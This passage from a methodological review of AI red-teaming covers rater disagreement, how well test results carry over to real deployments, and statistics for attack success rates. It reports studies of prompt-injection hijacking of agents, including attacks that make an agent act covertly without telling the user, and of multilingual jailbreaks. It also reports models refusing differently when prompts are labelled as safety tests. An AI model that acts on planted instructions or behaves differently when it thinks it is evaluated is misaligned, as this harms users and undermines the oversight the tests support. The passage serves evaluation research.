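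Agreement within ethnic groups varied, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another most on a standard measure of agreement between raters, while white raters agreed most on two measures of how concentrated the answers were. *GRASP* (2023) uses the same conversations to develop a framework for assessing whether disagreement among raters is related to the groups they belong to.

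Broad demographic groups can hide agreement within narrower ones. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a study of AI-generated images, found that women as a whole agreed with one another less than women of particular ethnic backgrounds did. Its diverse raters flagged images reflecting social bias that experts had rated safe, but only the experts objected to some violent images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduced a dataset of image ratings called DIVE, compared diverse raters with two automatic classifiers. The raters gave higher harm scores to sexual content that one classifier had flagged, and responded about equally to the other kinds of violation.

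These image studies fit the result from STAR, where judges from the targeted group flagged more conversations than outsiders did, though the image studies didn't involve attacks on language models. It isn't safe to assume that ratings from experts or from a general crowd represent everyone's views.

### What a majority vote removes

The usual way to handle disagreement among raters is to take a vote. This works well when one answer is correct and raters make independent mistakes. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote among three is wrong about 10% of the time, and among five about 6%.

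Voting helps much less when raters make the same mistakes. Erez and colleagues combined three judge models by majority vote and got 88% accuracy, slightly below the best single judge's 89%. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. Franco's rule that four of five judge models must agree has the same limitation. If each judge wrongly flagged 10% of harmless responses, the panel would flag about one in 2,000 of them when the judges' mistakes were independent, but one in ten when all five made their mistakes on the same responses.

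Majority voting causes a worse problem when raters disagree because a response harms some people and not others. Suppose a fifth of raters belong to a group that a response insults in coded language. Nine in ten of that group recognise the insult, as do one in ten of the other raters, so 26% of all raters will flag the response. A panel of five drawn at random has an 11% chance of producing a majority against it, and a panel of 101 has almost no chance. Adding raters is the right remedy for random error, but here it makes the vote more certain to override this group's judgement.

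It is better to decide from the threat model whose judgement defines success than to count a response as harmful if anyone objects. If 104 raters each object by mistake 5% of the time, almost every harmless response will draw at least one objection. A few chemists are better judges than any crowd of whether instructions for a poison would work, because that is a factual question. But whether a response demeans a group depends partly on how its members understand it, so the success rate based on their judgements should appear separately from everyone else's.

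Before they vote, testers can check whether a disagreement reflects a real difference. If the same people give different answers when they see a response again, much of the disagreement is noise. The difference is probably real if members of a group are consistent and agree with one another more than with outsiders. This is hard to establish with small groups. DICES had 13 multiracial raters after the careless ones were removed, so two people who flagged everything could raise that group's rate by as much as 15 points.

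## Do test results carry over to real users and deployments?

The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another who asks the same question. Advice to pay off a debt as fast as possible may suit someone with savings but leave someone without savings unable to pay the rent. A test that scores only the request and the response can't detect this difference, and it may also miss the effect of the app, tools or language people use with the model.

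### The same advice for different users

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a safety score changes when the judge knows who is asking. The study tested ordinary questions about health and money, not attacks, but it matters for red teaming because an attack success rate (ASR) is usually calculated as if a response were equally harmful to everyone who receives it.

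The researchers used Reddit posts to write questions that anyone might ask, six for each of four health themes and four financial ones. They then recruited people who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice, and asked them to invent clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 facts, such as income and debt. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made one another worse, such as poverty, isolation and a chronic illness.

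GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 model then rated every response from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in its prompt.

For a generic user, the responses scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, the same responses scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", with all three models and on both topics. For users of medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point on health and hardly changed on money, and for the least vulnerable it was 5 to 6. The generic score was therefore slightly too low for the least vulnerable users and much too high for the most vulnerable, and averaging over all users would partly cancel the two errors.

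Some of the fall was unavoidable because the prompts gave the models no information about the user. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. Ten professionals per theme ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. With more facts in the prompt, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from the judge without a profile.

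Choosing the added facts by one ranking rather than the other made no significant difference. But the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health themes and 3.75 for financial ones, so the prompts with five facts were nearly the same under both rankings.

All of these ratings came from one judge model with two prompts, and Kempermann and colleagues didn't check them against human experts' judgements. They cite the consistent pattern across three models and two topics as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. That is weak evidence because the same judge rated everything, and the pattern would look the same if the judge scored any response lower whenever the prompt listed a person's misfortunes. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

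In the threat model from the first section, the success criterion s depends only on the request and the response. For some harms, it would also need to depend on the user. Adding the user would change little for a request about a biological weapon, whose victims are other people, but it could matter a lot for self-harm or for an attack that makes a user's own assistant harm them.

### The system around the model

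Most people use a model through an app or website that adds its own instructions, filters and tools. Most testers use an API, which lets programs send text to a model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared these two ways of using OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in.

The study used 401 multiple-choice questions: 198 from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which tests knowledge about safety. Each question went to the ChatGPT website and to the API, with web search on and off, three times under each condition. This produced 4,812 responses within a week. The table gives the share of correct answers and the share of questions whose three answers were not all the same.

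| | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ: correct | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| BBQ: inconsistent | 13.1% | 14.7% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench: correct | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| SafetyBench: inconsistent | 6.4% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

Web search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by up to eight percentage points. On SafetyBench, it also changed whether the website or the API scored higher. A tester converting API results into website results would therefore need a different correction depending on whether search is on.

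The website and the API differ only slightly, and much of the disagreement between them would have occurred by chance. On BBQ without search, two API responses to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time, and two website responses disagreed 10.0% of the time. An API response and a website response disagreed 13.0% of the time. Across the whole study, the extra disagreement between interfaces was statistically significant.

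On SafetyBench without search, 85.9% of answers were correct on the website and 88.5% through the API. Encarnación and colleagues overstate this difference when they describe the website's responses as roughly half as likely to be correct. They estimate that the odds of a correct answer on the website were 0.53 times the odds through the API, but that ratio applies to a single question, and many questions are so easy or so hard that halving the odds barely changes the average.

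They also argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That is true for an attacker who needs only one answer, but the study has very little data on refusals because the model refused only six times, always on BBQ with search off.

This test used one model on multiple-choice questions, without attacks, and it can't show which part of the website made the difference. In red teaming, API tests could overstate or understate a website's vulnerability. The website's filters might stop attacks that work through the API, while its search tool might bring in planted text that an API test without search wouldn't include.

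### Prompts that look like tests

A test can also mislead if a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Burnat and Davidson (2026) ran a pilot study of this in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, using 20 tasks, each worded two ways. They introduced each wording as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, and as a standalone request. They collected seven responses to each resulting prompt, or 840 per model. They tested five models trained to follow instructions, and also tested one of them, OLMo-3, as it was before that training.

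The trained OLMo-3 refused 59.3% of the time under the test label, 55.0% under the live label and 47.5% under the neutral label. The difference in refusal rates between the test and neutral labels was significant (p = 0.007), but the difference between the test and live labels was not. The model gave 10 harmful responses out of 280 under the test label and 20 out of 280 under the live label (p = 0.024). One task accounted for 29 of its 48 harmful responses across the three labels.

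The other four trained models instead refused 7 to 20 percentage points less often under the test label than under the live one. The test label cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusals by 19.6 points and raised its harmful compliance by 17.5 points. A test with such a label would make OLMo-3 look safer than it is in use, and Llama-3.1-8B more dangerous.

Before its instruction training, OLMo-3 also refused less under the test label, which suggests that the training reversed the pattern. Burnat and Davidson didn't examine the training data, so they can't say what in it might have caused the reversal.

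The contrast between the models depends on the judge. The main judge assessed whether a response helped with the harmful task. A second judge checked whether the response contained unsafe material. It also found less harm from OLMo-3 under the test label, but most of the differences between OLMo-3 and the other models were no longer significant.

The label's wording is another problem because it mentions safety as well as evaluation, and a model might become more careful at the word "safety" in any setting. Real tests also seldom carry such a label, and the study doesn't show whether models recognise tests without one. Burnat and Davidson say that they measured behaviour, not intent. They plan a study with 480 tasks, but they forecast that it would take 884 to reliably detect a difference in refusals between test and live conditions as small as OLMo-3's.

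### Agents with different tasks and tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending email or running commands. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes experiments on hijacking agents with planted text. The experiments tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the hijacking rates are out of date, but the differences between them are still useful.

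The agent worked in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Red teamers wrote new attacks using some of the workspace tasks and tried them on other workspace tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the red teamers had not designed them for those settings. The agent's resistance to old attacks was therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to new ones.

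Results also varied by what the attacker wanted the agent to do. The average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57%. The rate was high for getting the agent to download and run a malicious program and low for stealing data and then demanding a ransom. The average gave sending a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as the data theft.

When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose to 80%. Because this is still well short of 100%, some attacks must have had little or no chance of working however often the attacker tried, while others only needed more attempts.

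A later public competition covered more models and kinds of agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without mentioning it in its final reply to the user.

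| Kind of agent | Scenarios | ASR per attempt | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% |
| Operates a computer through its screen | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% |
| Writes and edits code | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% |

The intervals understate the uncertainty in any general claim about kinds of agent. The first is about as wide as would be expected from 90,000 independent attempts, but a few skilled participants supplied a disproportionate share of the successes, and all the results for computer use come from eight scenarios. The order of the kinds of agent by attack success also varied by model. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it used tools. Only one strategy was among the three most effective for more than one kind of agent.

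Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the competition, with only 0.5% of all attempts against it succeeding. But at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) that count towards the main results, and when the researchers reran attacks that had already worked on Opus 4.5, at least half worked again. The 0.5% is an average over attempts by a mixed crowd, many of whom were experimenting, so someone who already has a working attack is much more likely to succeed than that figure suggests.

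The success rate also depends on whether an attack must stay hidden. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts triggered the harmful action, and roughly half of those also met the other conditions, which gives the reported 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant for an agent that works overnight with nobody reading its replies.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages over attempts, so the best attacker with the same information could succeed more often. The organisers also turned off step-by-step reasoning in 10 of the 13 models, so the results for those models may not carry over to deployments that use it. In a later check, the model Kimi K2 resisted attacks slightly better with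 reasoning on.

An attack's success depended as much on the model it came from as on the model it targeted. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model. A tester who used only the Qwen3 VL attacks would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though it was vulnerable in at least 13 scenarios.

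CAISI, which helped with the analysis, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help people choose a model for an agent. That seems reasonable when the difference is as large as 0.5% versus 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates themselves as measures of security in real deployments.

The organisers have repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They intended to use new scenarios and the latest models each time. A fall in the success rate between rounds could therefore mean safer models or harder scenarios, unless some models or scenarios appear in both.

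### Languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two models in ten languages by nine government bodies, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, including some harmless ones. The institutes translated all or part of the set, and people fluent in each language judged whether the responses were acceptable.

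The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both from 2024, identified in the results only as A and B. On average, 85.1% of A's responses and 73.7% of B's were acceptable. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English results. Jailbreak protection was the weakest category overall. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

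On privacy, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8 points for model A and about 14 points for model B. Kiswahili results differed between the two models by up to 31 points in a single category. A general correction for "non-English" would be wrong for some harms and models, so testers need results for each combination of language, harm and model that matters.

The criteria covered relevance as well as safety, so an unacceptable response wasn't necessarily dangerous. Incoherent answers, which were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, fail the user but don't help an attacker.

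A model judge would have made the comparison less reliable. Its verdict differed from the human verdict on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common reason was a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often rated these responses acceptable, so relying on it would probably have made the models look safer, by different amounts in different languages.

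Each institute labelled its own languages with few human annotators, so one language could score lower because its annotators were stricter. However, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. They also relied on one run per language. For the jailbreak tests, they pasted the system's instructions and the attacker's text into a single message, whereas a deployed system would usually keep them separate.

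Even a faithful translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese responses by the law and culture that apply to immigrants from Hong Kong living in Canada. In Canada, the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired at the start of 2016, so complying with a prompt designed to test for a copyright violation would not have violated copyright.

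*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published joint exercises by the network of government institutes: a pilot in November 2024 and two more in February and July 2025. The language results come from the February exercise, and the July exercise was about agents. The paper found no later exercise, so the network has published no joint test of how current models behave across languages.

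### Why a clean result needs an assumption

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states the problem formally. Let h(q) be 1 if the system responds harmfully to request q and 0 if it doesn't. Testers draw requests from a distribution Q, and users from a distribution P. A test with no harmful responses limits how large the average of h can be under Q but not under P, because all the harmful responses could come from requests that testers almost never send and users almost always do.

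For example, suppose a system refuses every harmful request in English and answers every one in Telugu. It would get a perfect score on an English test of any size. That score would be correct for English, but the system would fail on every harmful request in a service whose users all wrote in Telugu.

An assumption about how use differs from the test can supply the missing link. Sort the requests into types, and suppose that each type has the same failure rate in the test and in use. If no type is more than c times as common in use as in the test, then

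failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in the test.

Kaur calculates that if 520 independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate under Q is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If c is 10, the failure rate in use is then below 5.7%. If users send a type of request that the test left out, no value of c is large enough. Testers who knew the share of every request type could improve on this bound by reweighting the results, as in the earlier fraud and hacking example.

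The assumption of equal failure rates may be harder to defend. In CAISI's hijacking test, the environment and the malicious goals stayed the same, but new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Matching the test's topics to those of real requests would not have revealed this increase, because only the attackers' methods had changed.

### How far benchmarks are from ordinary use

Kaur also measured how closely the text of test requests resembles what people send. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity compares distinctive words, and the other compares sentence meanings, which a neural network represents as lists of numbers.

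| Average similarity | Distinctive words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark requests | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark requests and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark requests were thus 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to real queries. Questions on any single subject, such as cooking, would probably also be more similar to one another than to a general mixture of questions. The result confirms that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but few people would have expected lists of harmful requests to do so.

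By two other measures, the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the real queries (0.014–0.022 and 0.014–0.020, respectively). Agreement between AdvBench and HarmBench therefore isn't evidence that both reflect real use. Kaur describes them as covering a narrow and partly redundant region, which is hard to reconcile with the distance between them.

These distances don't measure how closely the benchmarks match real attack traffic. The real queries are a sample of ordinary use, while a deployed system also receives requests from people who intend harm, including attacks in other languages, in code or disguised as role play. A benchmark could be far from ordinary conversation and close to what attackers send, which is what its designers want. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one a higher priority than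 enlarging the benchmarks.

Two requests can also share nearly all their words and have very different chances of success, as the experiments on rewording showed. Even with a record of real attacks, testers would still have to measure how often each kind succeeds against the system they are testing.

### Testing one system in three ways

In the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), NIST (2025) compared test results with results from conditions closer to real use. Each application went through three kinds of test. *Model testing* used a fixed list of prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to break the application's rules. In *field testing*, people used it for an ordinary task.

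The three tasks were discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning a meal around dietary restrictions, and planning a trip. Each stood in for a more serious risk. The plot, for example, represented private or dangerous information. An application could also break the rules by withholding something it should have provided.

Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations in total, and human testers answered questionnaires. NIST converted the results into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The table gives example scores for three applications, first for all indicators combined and then for the annotators' question about whether the application had broken a rule.

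| Application and measure | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning: all indicators | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| A, trip planning: broken rules | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| B, television: all indicators | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| B, television: broken rules | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| C, meal planning: all indicators | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| C, meal planning: broken rules | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

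NIST warns against comparing the applications, since each had a different task. The ranking of the kinds of test also differs between applications. On all indicators, red teaming gave the riskiest result for A, field testing for B and model testing for C. A developer who had run only model testing, which used fixed prompts, would have seen the least risky result for A and the riskiest for C.

The question about broken rules is closer to an ordinary red-teaming result. Its scores were higher in red teaming than in field testing for all three applications, as expected when people are trying to cause failures. But the gap ranged from less than half a point for A to more than two points for B, so subtracting a fixed amount from the red-teaming scores would not have predicted the field results.

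The model testing scores depend on only five prompts for the trip planner, three for the television task and eight for the meal planner. One meal planner prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Replacing one or two prompts could have changed the ranking. The field testers also differed from ordinary users because NIST assigned them their tasks.

The largest assumption is that harmless tasks can stand in for dangerous ones. Developers train models heavily to withhold instructions for weapons, but probably hardly train them at all not to reveal the ending of a television series. An application could reveal the ending and still withhold the weapons instructions, and the pilot has no data on whether performance on the two kinds of task is correlated.

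## Which statistical methods keep the variation visible?

Dividing total successes by total attempts hides how results varied by request, tester and deployment context, even if the red team recorded all three for every attempt. Analyses that keep this variation visible range from a table of separate rates to models that estimate several sources of variation at once. The more complex analyses can extract more information from small groups, but they require more assumptions about those groups.

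### A rate and an interval for each group

The simplest method is to give each group's attack success rate (ASR), the number of attempts behind it and a 95% confidence interval. For a rate r from n attempts, the usual standard error is

SE = √[ r(1 − r) / n ],

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of r. Thirty successes in 100 attempts give an interval of 21–39%, while three in ten give 2–58%.

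This formula assumes that the attempts are independent and numerous. If a group has no successes in ten attempts, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten refusals don't prove the system safe. An exact interval calculated from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes, has an upper limit of 31%.

Bootstrapping, which recalculates a rate on thousands of random resamples of the data, fails in the same way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests against several small open models. Where an attack never succeeded, their bootstrap interval ran from 0% to 0%, so they used an exact upper limit of 3.6% instead.

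The bootstrap did even worse on at-least-once rates. Zhang and colleagues simulated a test in which every attempt had a 1% chance of success, so 63.4% of requests should succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The 95% intervals contained that figure in only 4% of the simulated datasets. Resampling can drop a request's only success but can't add one to a request that had none, so the intervals came out too low.

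Some statisticians prefer to report nothing about very small groups. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a package, evalstats, that gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This rule prevents overconfident claims, but a safety report that followed it would give no figures for the groups whose problems are easiest to miss. If testers report an interval from 0% to 31%, readers can at least see how uncertain the result is.

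When the groups overlap, separate rates by tester and by request also won't show whether the most successful tester simply had the easiest requests.

### Clustered standard errors

Attempts at the same request tend to turn out alike, so 200 attempts at 20 requests usually carry less information than single attempts at 200 requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a remedy from the social sciences to language-model testing. It keeps the ordinary average but calculates the standard error from whole clusters, such as all the attempts at one request. Apart from a negligible correction, the formula is

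clustered SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ],

where s_ic is the outcome of attempt i in cluster c (1 or 0) and s̄ is the average of all n outcomes. The inner sum adds up a cluster's deviations from the average before squaring them. If the outcomes within a cluster agree, the deviations accumulate. If they are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel.

Suppose four of the 20 requests succeed on all ten attempts and the other 16 never succeed. The ASR per attempt is 20%, and treating the 200 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. In the clustered formula, each of the four successful requests contributes (10 × 0.8)² = 64 and each of the others contributes (10 × −0.2)² = 4, for a total of 320. The standard error is √320 / 200, or 8.9 points. A test with one attempt at each of the 20 requests would have the same standard error, so the extra 180 attempts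 did not make the estimate more precise.

Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests of ability. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. On another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so evaluators can't know the size of the correction without looking at the data.

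The method assumes that clusters are independent. It is unreliable with few clusters because five testers, for example, provide only five numbers for estimating how much testers differ. In its basic form, it handles only one kind of cluster at a time. It also returns a single average, so a reader learns how uncertain the 20% is but not that four requests account for all of it.

For comparing two systems on the same requests, Miller recommends subtracting their results request by request. Requests that succeed easily against one system tend to succeed easily against the other, and the subtraction removes this shared variation:

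SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B ).

If each system's rate has a standard error of four points and the correlation is 0.5, a paired comparison lowers the standard error of the difference from 5.7 points to 4, which halves the variance. (Miller reports a reduction of a third in an example with the same correlation, but his formula gives a half.) *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also recommends paired comparisons by default.

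### A fixed list or the requests it represents

Whether a standard error should allow for the choice of requests depends on the claim being made. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two kinds of score from the first section *benchmark accuracy*, which covers only the questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy*, which covers the wider population of similar questions.

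Likewise, a claim about an ASR must allow for chance between attempts, and also for differences between requests if it is about the population rather than the fixed list. In the earlier example, where a fifth of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the ASR on the list is exactly 20%, and the standard error of four points applies only to the population.

Two systems can differ significantly on a fixed list of questions without differing significantly across the population of questions the list was drawn from. NIST points out that the simplest standard error, which treats each question's score as one independent observation, is valid for the population but too large for the list.

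A developer who wants to know whether a new version refuses the 100 requests that succeeded against the old one needs the rate on that list. Anyone making claims about future attackers needs at least the population rate, which may still not be enough because the population contains only requests similar to those on the list.

### A term for each source of variation

A mixed model estimates the average and the differences between groups together. For an attempt at request i by tester j in deployment context d, a simple version for red teaming is

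log[ p / (1 − p) ] = b + Rᵢ + Tⱼ + D_d.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1. The terms on the right have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | Log-odds of success for a typical request, tester and context |
| Rᵢ | How much more easily request i succeeds than a typical one |
| Tⱼ | How much more successful tester j is than a typical one |
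| D_d | How much more vulnerable the system is in context d than in a typical one |

The last three are *random effects*. The model treats the requests in the test as a sample from a wider population and assumes that their effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation estimated from the data. It does the same for testers and contexts.

If b is −2, a typical attempt has a 12% chance of success. A tester with an effect of +1 raises that to 27%. On a request with an effect of +2, the typical tester succeeds 50% of the time and the +1 tester 73% of the time. The same tester effect adds 15 percentage points in the first case and 23 in the second, because equal steps in log-odds can produce different changes in probability.

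The analysis returns b, the three standard deviations and an estimate for every request, tester and context. The standard deviations show where the variation comes from, which an average cannot show. NIST gives an example from two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. On the set about small tables of data, the models' results were more consistent on each question but differed more between questions. On the set about whether arguments were logically valid, more of the variation came from inconsistency on the same question. These patterns are milder versions of hypothetical models B and A, respectively.

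Estimates for single questions can also expose faults in a test. Across the 22 models Keller and colleagues evaluated, the difficulty of questions in one science test was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. In red teaming, a "harmful" request that succeeds against every model by a wide margin may be harmless.

Switching off a model's randomness is a poor way to simplify the analysis. Miller imagines true/false questions whose chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the randomness off, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single attempt stays the same, but repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

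Keller and colleagues found that when the assumptions hold, mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. But the assumptions can fail. A bell curve fits badly if most requests never succeed and a few always do. The model above also assumes that a good tester has the same advantage, in log-odds, on every request, but a chemist may be much better than other testers at requests about poisons and no better at requests about fraud. The model can allow for this with an extra term for each pair of tester and request, but distinguishing that term from chance requires each tester to try each request several times.

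Most tests include only two or three deployment contexts. A standard deviation estimated from so few groups is nearly worthless, as it was for the three kinds of harm in the study of testers' instructions. It is better to estimate each context's rate separately and make no claims about untested contexts.

### Why testers need to share requests

Suppose Ana attacks one set of requests and succeeds 40% of the time, while Ben attacks another set and succeeds 9% of the time. Ana may be the better tester, or she may have had easier requests. More attempts on the same sets won't show which explanation is right, because we can add any number to Ana's effect in the equation and subtract it from the effect of every request in her set without changing her predicted chance of success on any of them.

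In a *crossed* design, both testers attack both sets:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 20% |
| Ben | 20% | 9% |

The original design produced only the 40% and 9% rates. With all four rates, we can see that Ana does better on both sets and that the first set is easier for both testers. Each difference roughly doubles the rate.

Random assignment is a partial substitute. If the organisers assign requests at random and each tester gets a large number, the sets will be about equally difficult, but sets of ten may not be. If the request effects have a standard deviation of 2, the average difficulty of a random set of ten has a standard deviation of 0.63 (2 divided by √10), which could easily be larger than the real differences between testers.

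Testers can be compared without all attempting every request, as long as their requests overlap. Ana might share some requests with Ben, Ben might share some with a third tester, and so on. The comparison between the first tester and the last then depends on every overlap in between, so it is uncertain when testers share only a few requests.

*LearnLM* (2024) used a crossed design for a different purpose, evaluating AI tutors. Participants playing learners used every system several times, and experts assessed every system several times. A participant who was generous to all the tutors therefore couldn't make one look better than the others. The researchers used hierarchical regressions, a family that includes mixed models, because treating the repeated measurements as independent would have made the results seem more certain than they were.

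Crossing testers with requests doesn't suit every exercise. In Anthropic's early crowd exercise, workers thought up their own attacks, and giving everyone the same requests would have removed one part of their skill, choosing what to ask for. If the threat model includes attackers who choose their own targets, the tester effect should include that choice, but the analysis can't then measure how much of a tester's success came from picking easy requests.

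### One request or the average of many

Even with a perfect design, results from a mixed model can seem to conflict with the raw rates. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example from outside red teaming. The researchers asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out the main thing it referred to. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". Every model received every question, so question and model effects were crossed.

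Among the questions the models tried to answer, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0% when the information was missing. In these pooled figures, the odds of an error (the error rate divided by the rate of correct answers) rose by a factor of 1.69. The mixed model's estimate of this factor was 4.12, with a 95% interval from 2.76 to 6.14.

The 4.12 applies to a given question put to a given model, and the 1.69 to the average over all of them. Questions differed enormously in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 2.8 in log-odds. To see why this matters, imagine three requests and a jailbreak that multiplies the odds of success by four on each of them:

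| Request | Without the jailbreak | With the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always refused | 2% | 7.5% |
| Refused half the time | 50% | 80% |
| Nearly always answered | 98% | 99.5% |
| Average | 50% | 62.3% |

The odds for the average probability rise by a factor of only 1.7, because two of the three probabilities are too close to 0% or 100% to change much.

In the study by Sadi and colleagues, some of the gap may arise because the models asked for clarification or refused on about a third of the incomplete questions, so the two pooled error rates cover different sets of answers. A simpler check avoids this problem by using only the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions of a question. The model was right on only the complete version in 97 cases and on only the incomplete version in 20. Dividing 97 by 20 gives an odds ratio of 4.9, which is close to the mixed model's estimate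 and doesn't require difficulty to follow a bell curve.

A red team that wants to know how much a jailbreak helps with one particular request should use the jailbreak's effect with the request held fixed. To estimate how many more harmful responses a service would produce, it needs the change in the average rate of harmful responses, which depends on how many requests have a near-50% chance of producing one. If a report says "four times the odds" but omits the average rates with and without the jailbreak, readers may assume it means four times as many failures.

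For the same reason, the rate for a typical request is a poor estimate of the average. When b is −2, the typical attempt succeeds 12% of the time. If the effects of requests, testers and contexts have standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the average over all attempts is about 23%. Converting b directly into a percentage and reporting it as the ASR would give about half the true figure.

### Partial pooling by hand

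A mixed model's estimates for individual groups differ from the groups' raw rates because the model pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average. This *partial pooling* is easiest to follow in a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a distribution of plausible rates and updates it with the data.

Suppose that experience with similar groups suggests a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 18. Its mean is 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. For this calculation, it counts as 20 earlier attempts with two successes, and the real attempts simply join them:

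pooled estimate = (2 + successes) / (20 + attempts).

Two groups both have a raw rate of 30%, but one has had ten attempts and the other 100.

| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and attempts | 3 of 10 | 30 of 100 |
| Raw rate | 30% | 30% |
| Calculation | 5 / 30 | 32 / 120 |
| Pooled estimate | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| 95% credible interval | 6–32% | 19–35% |

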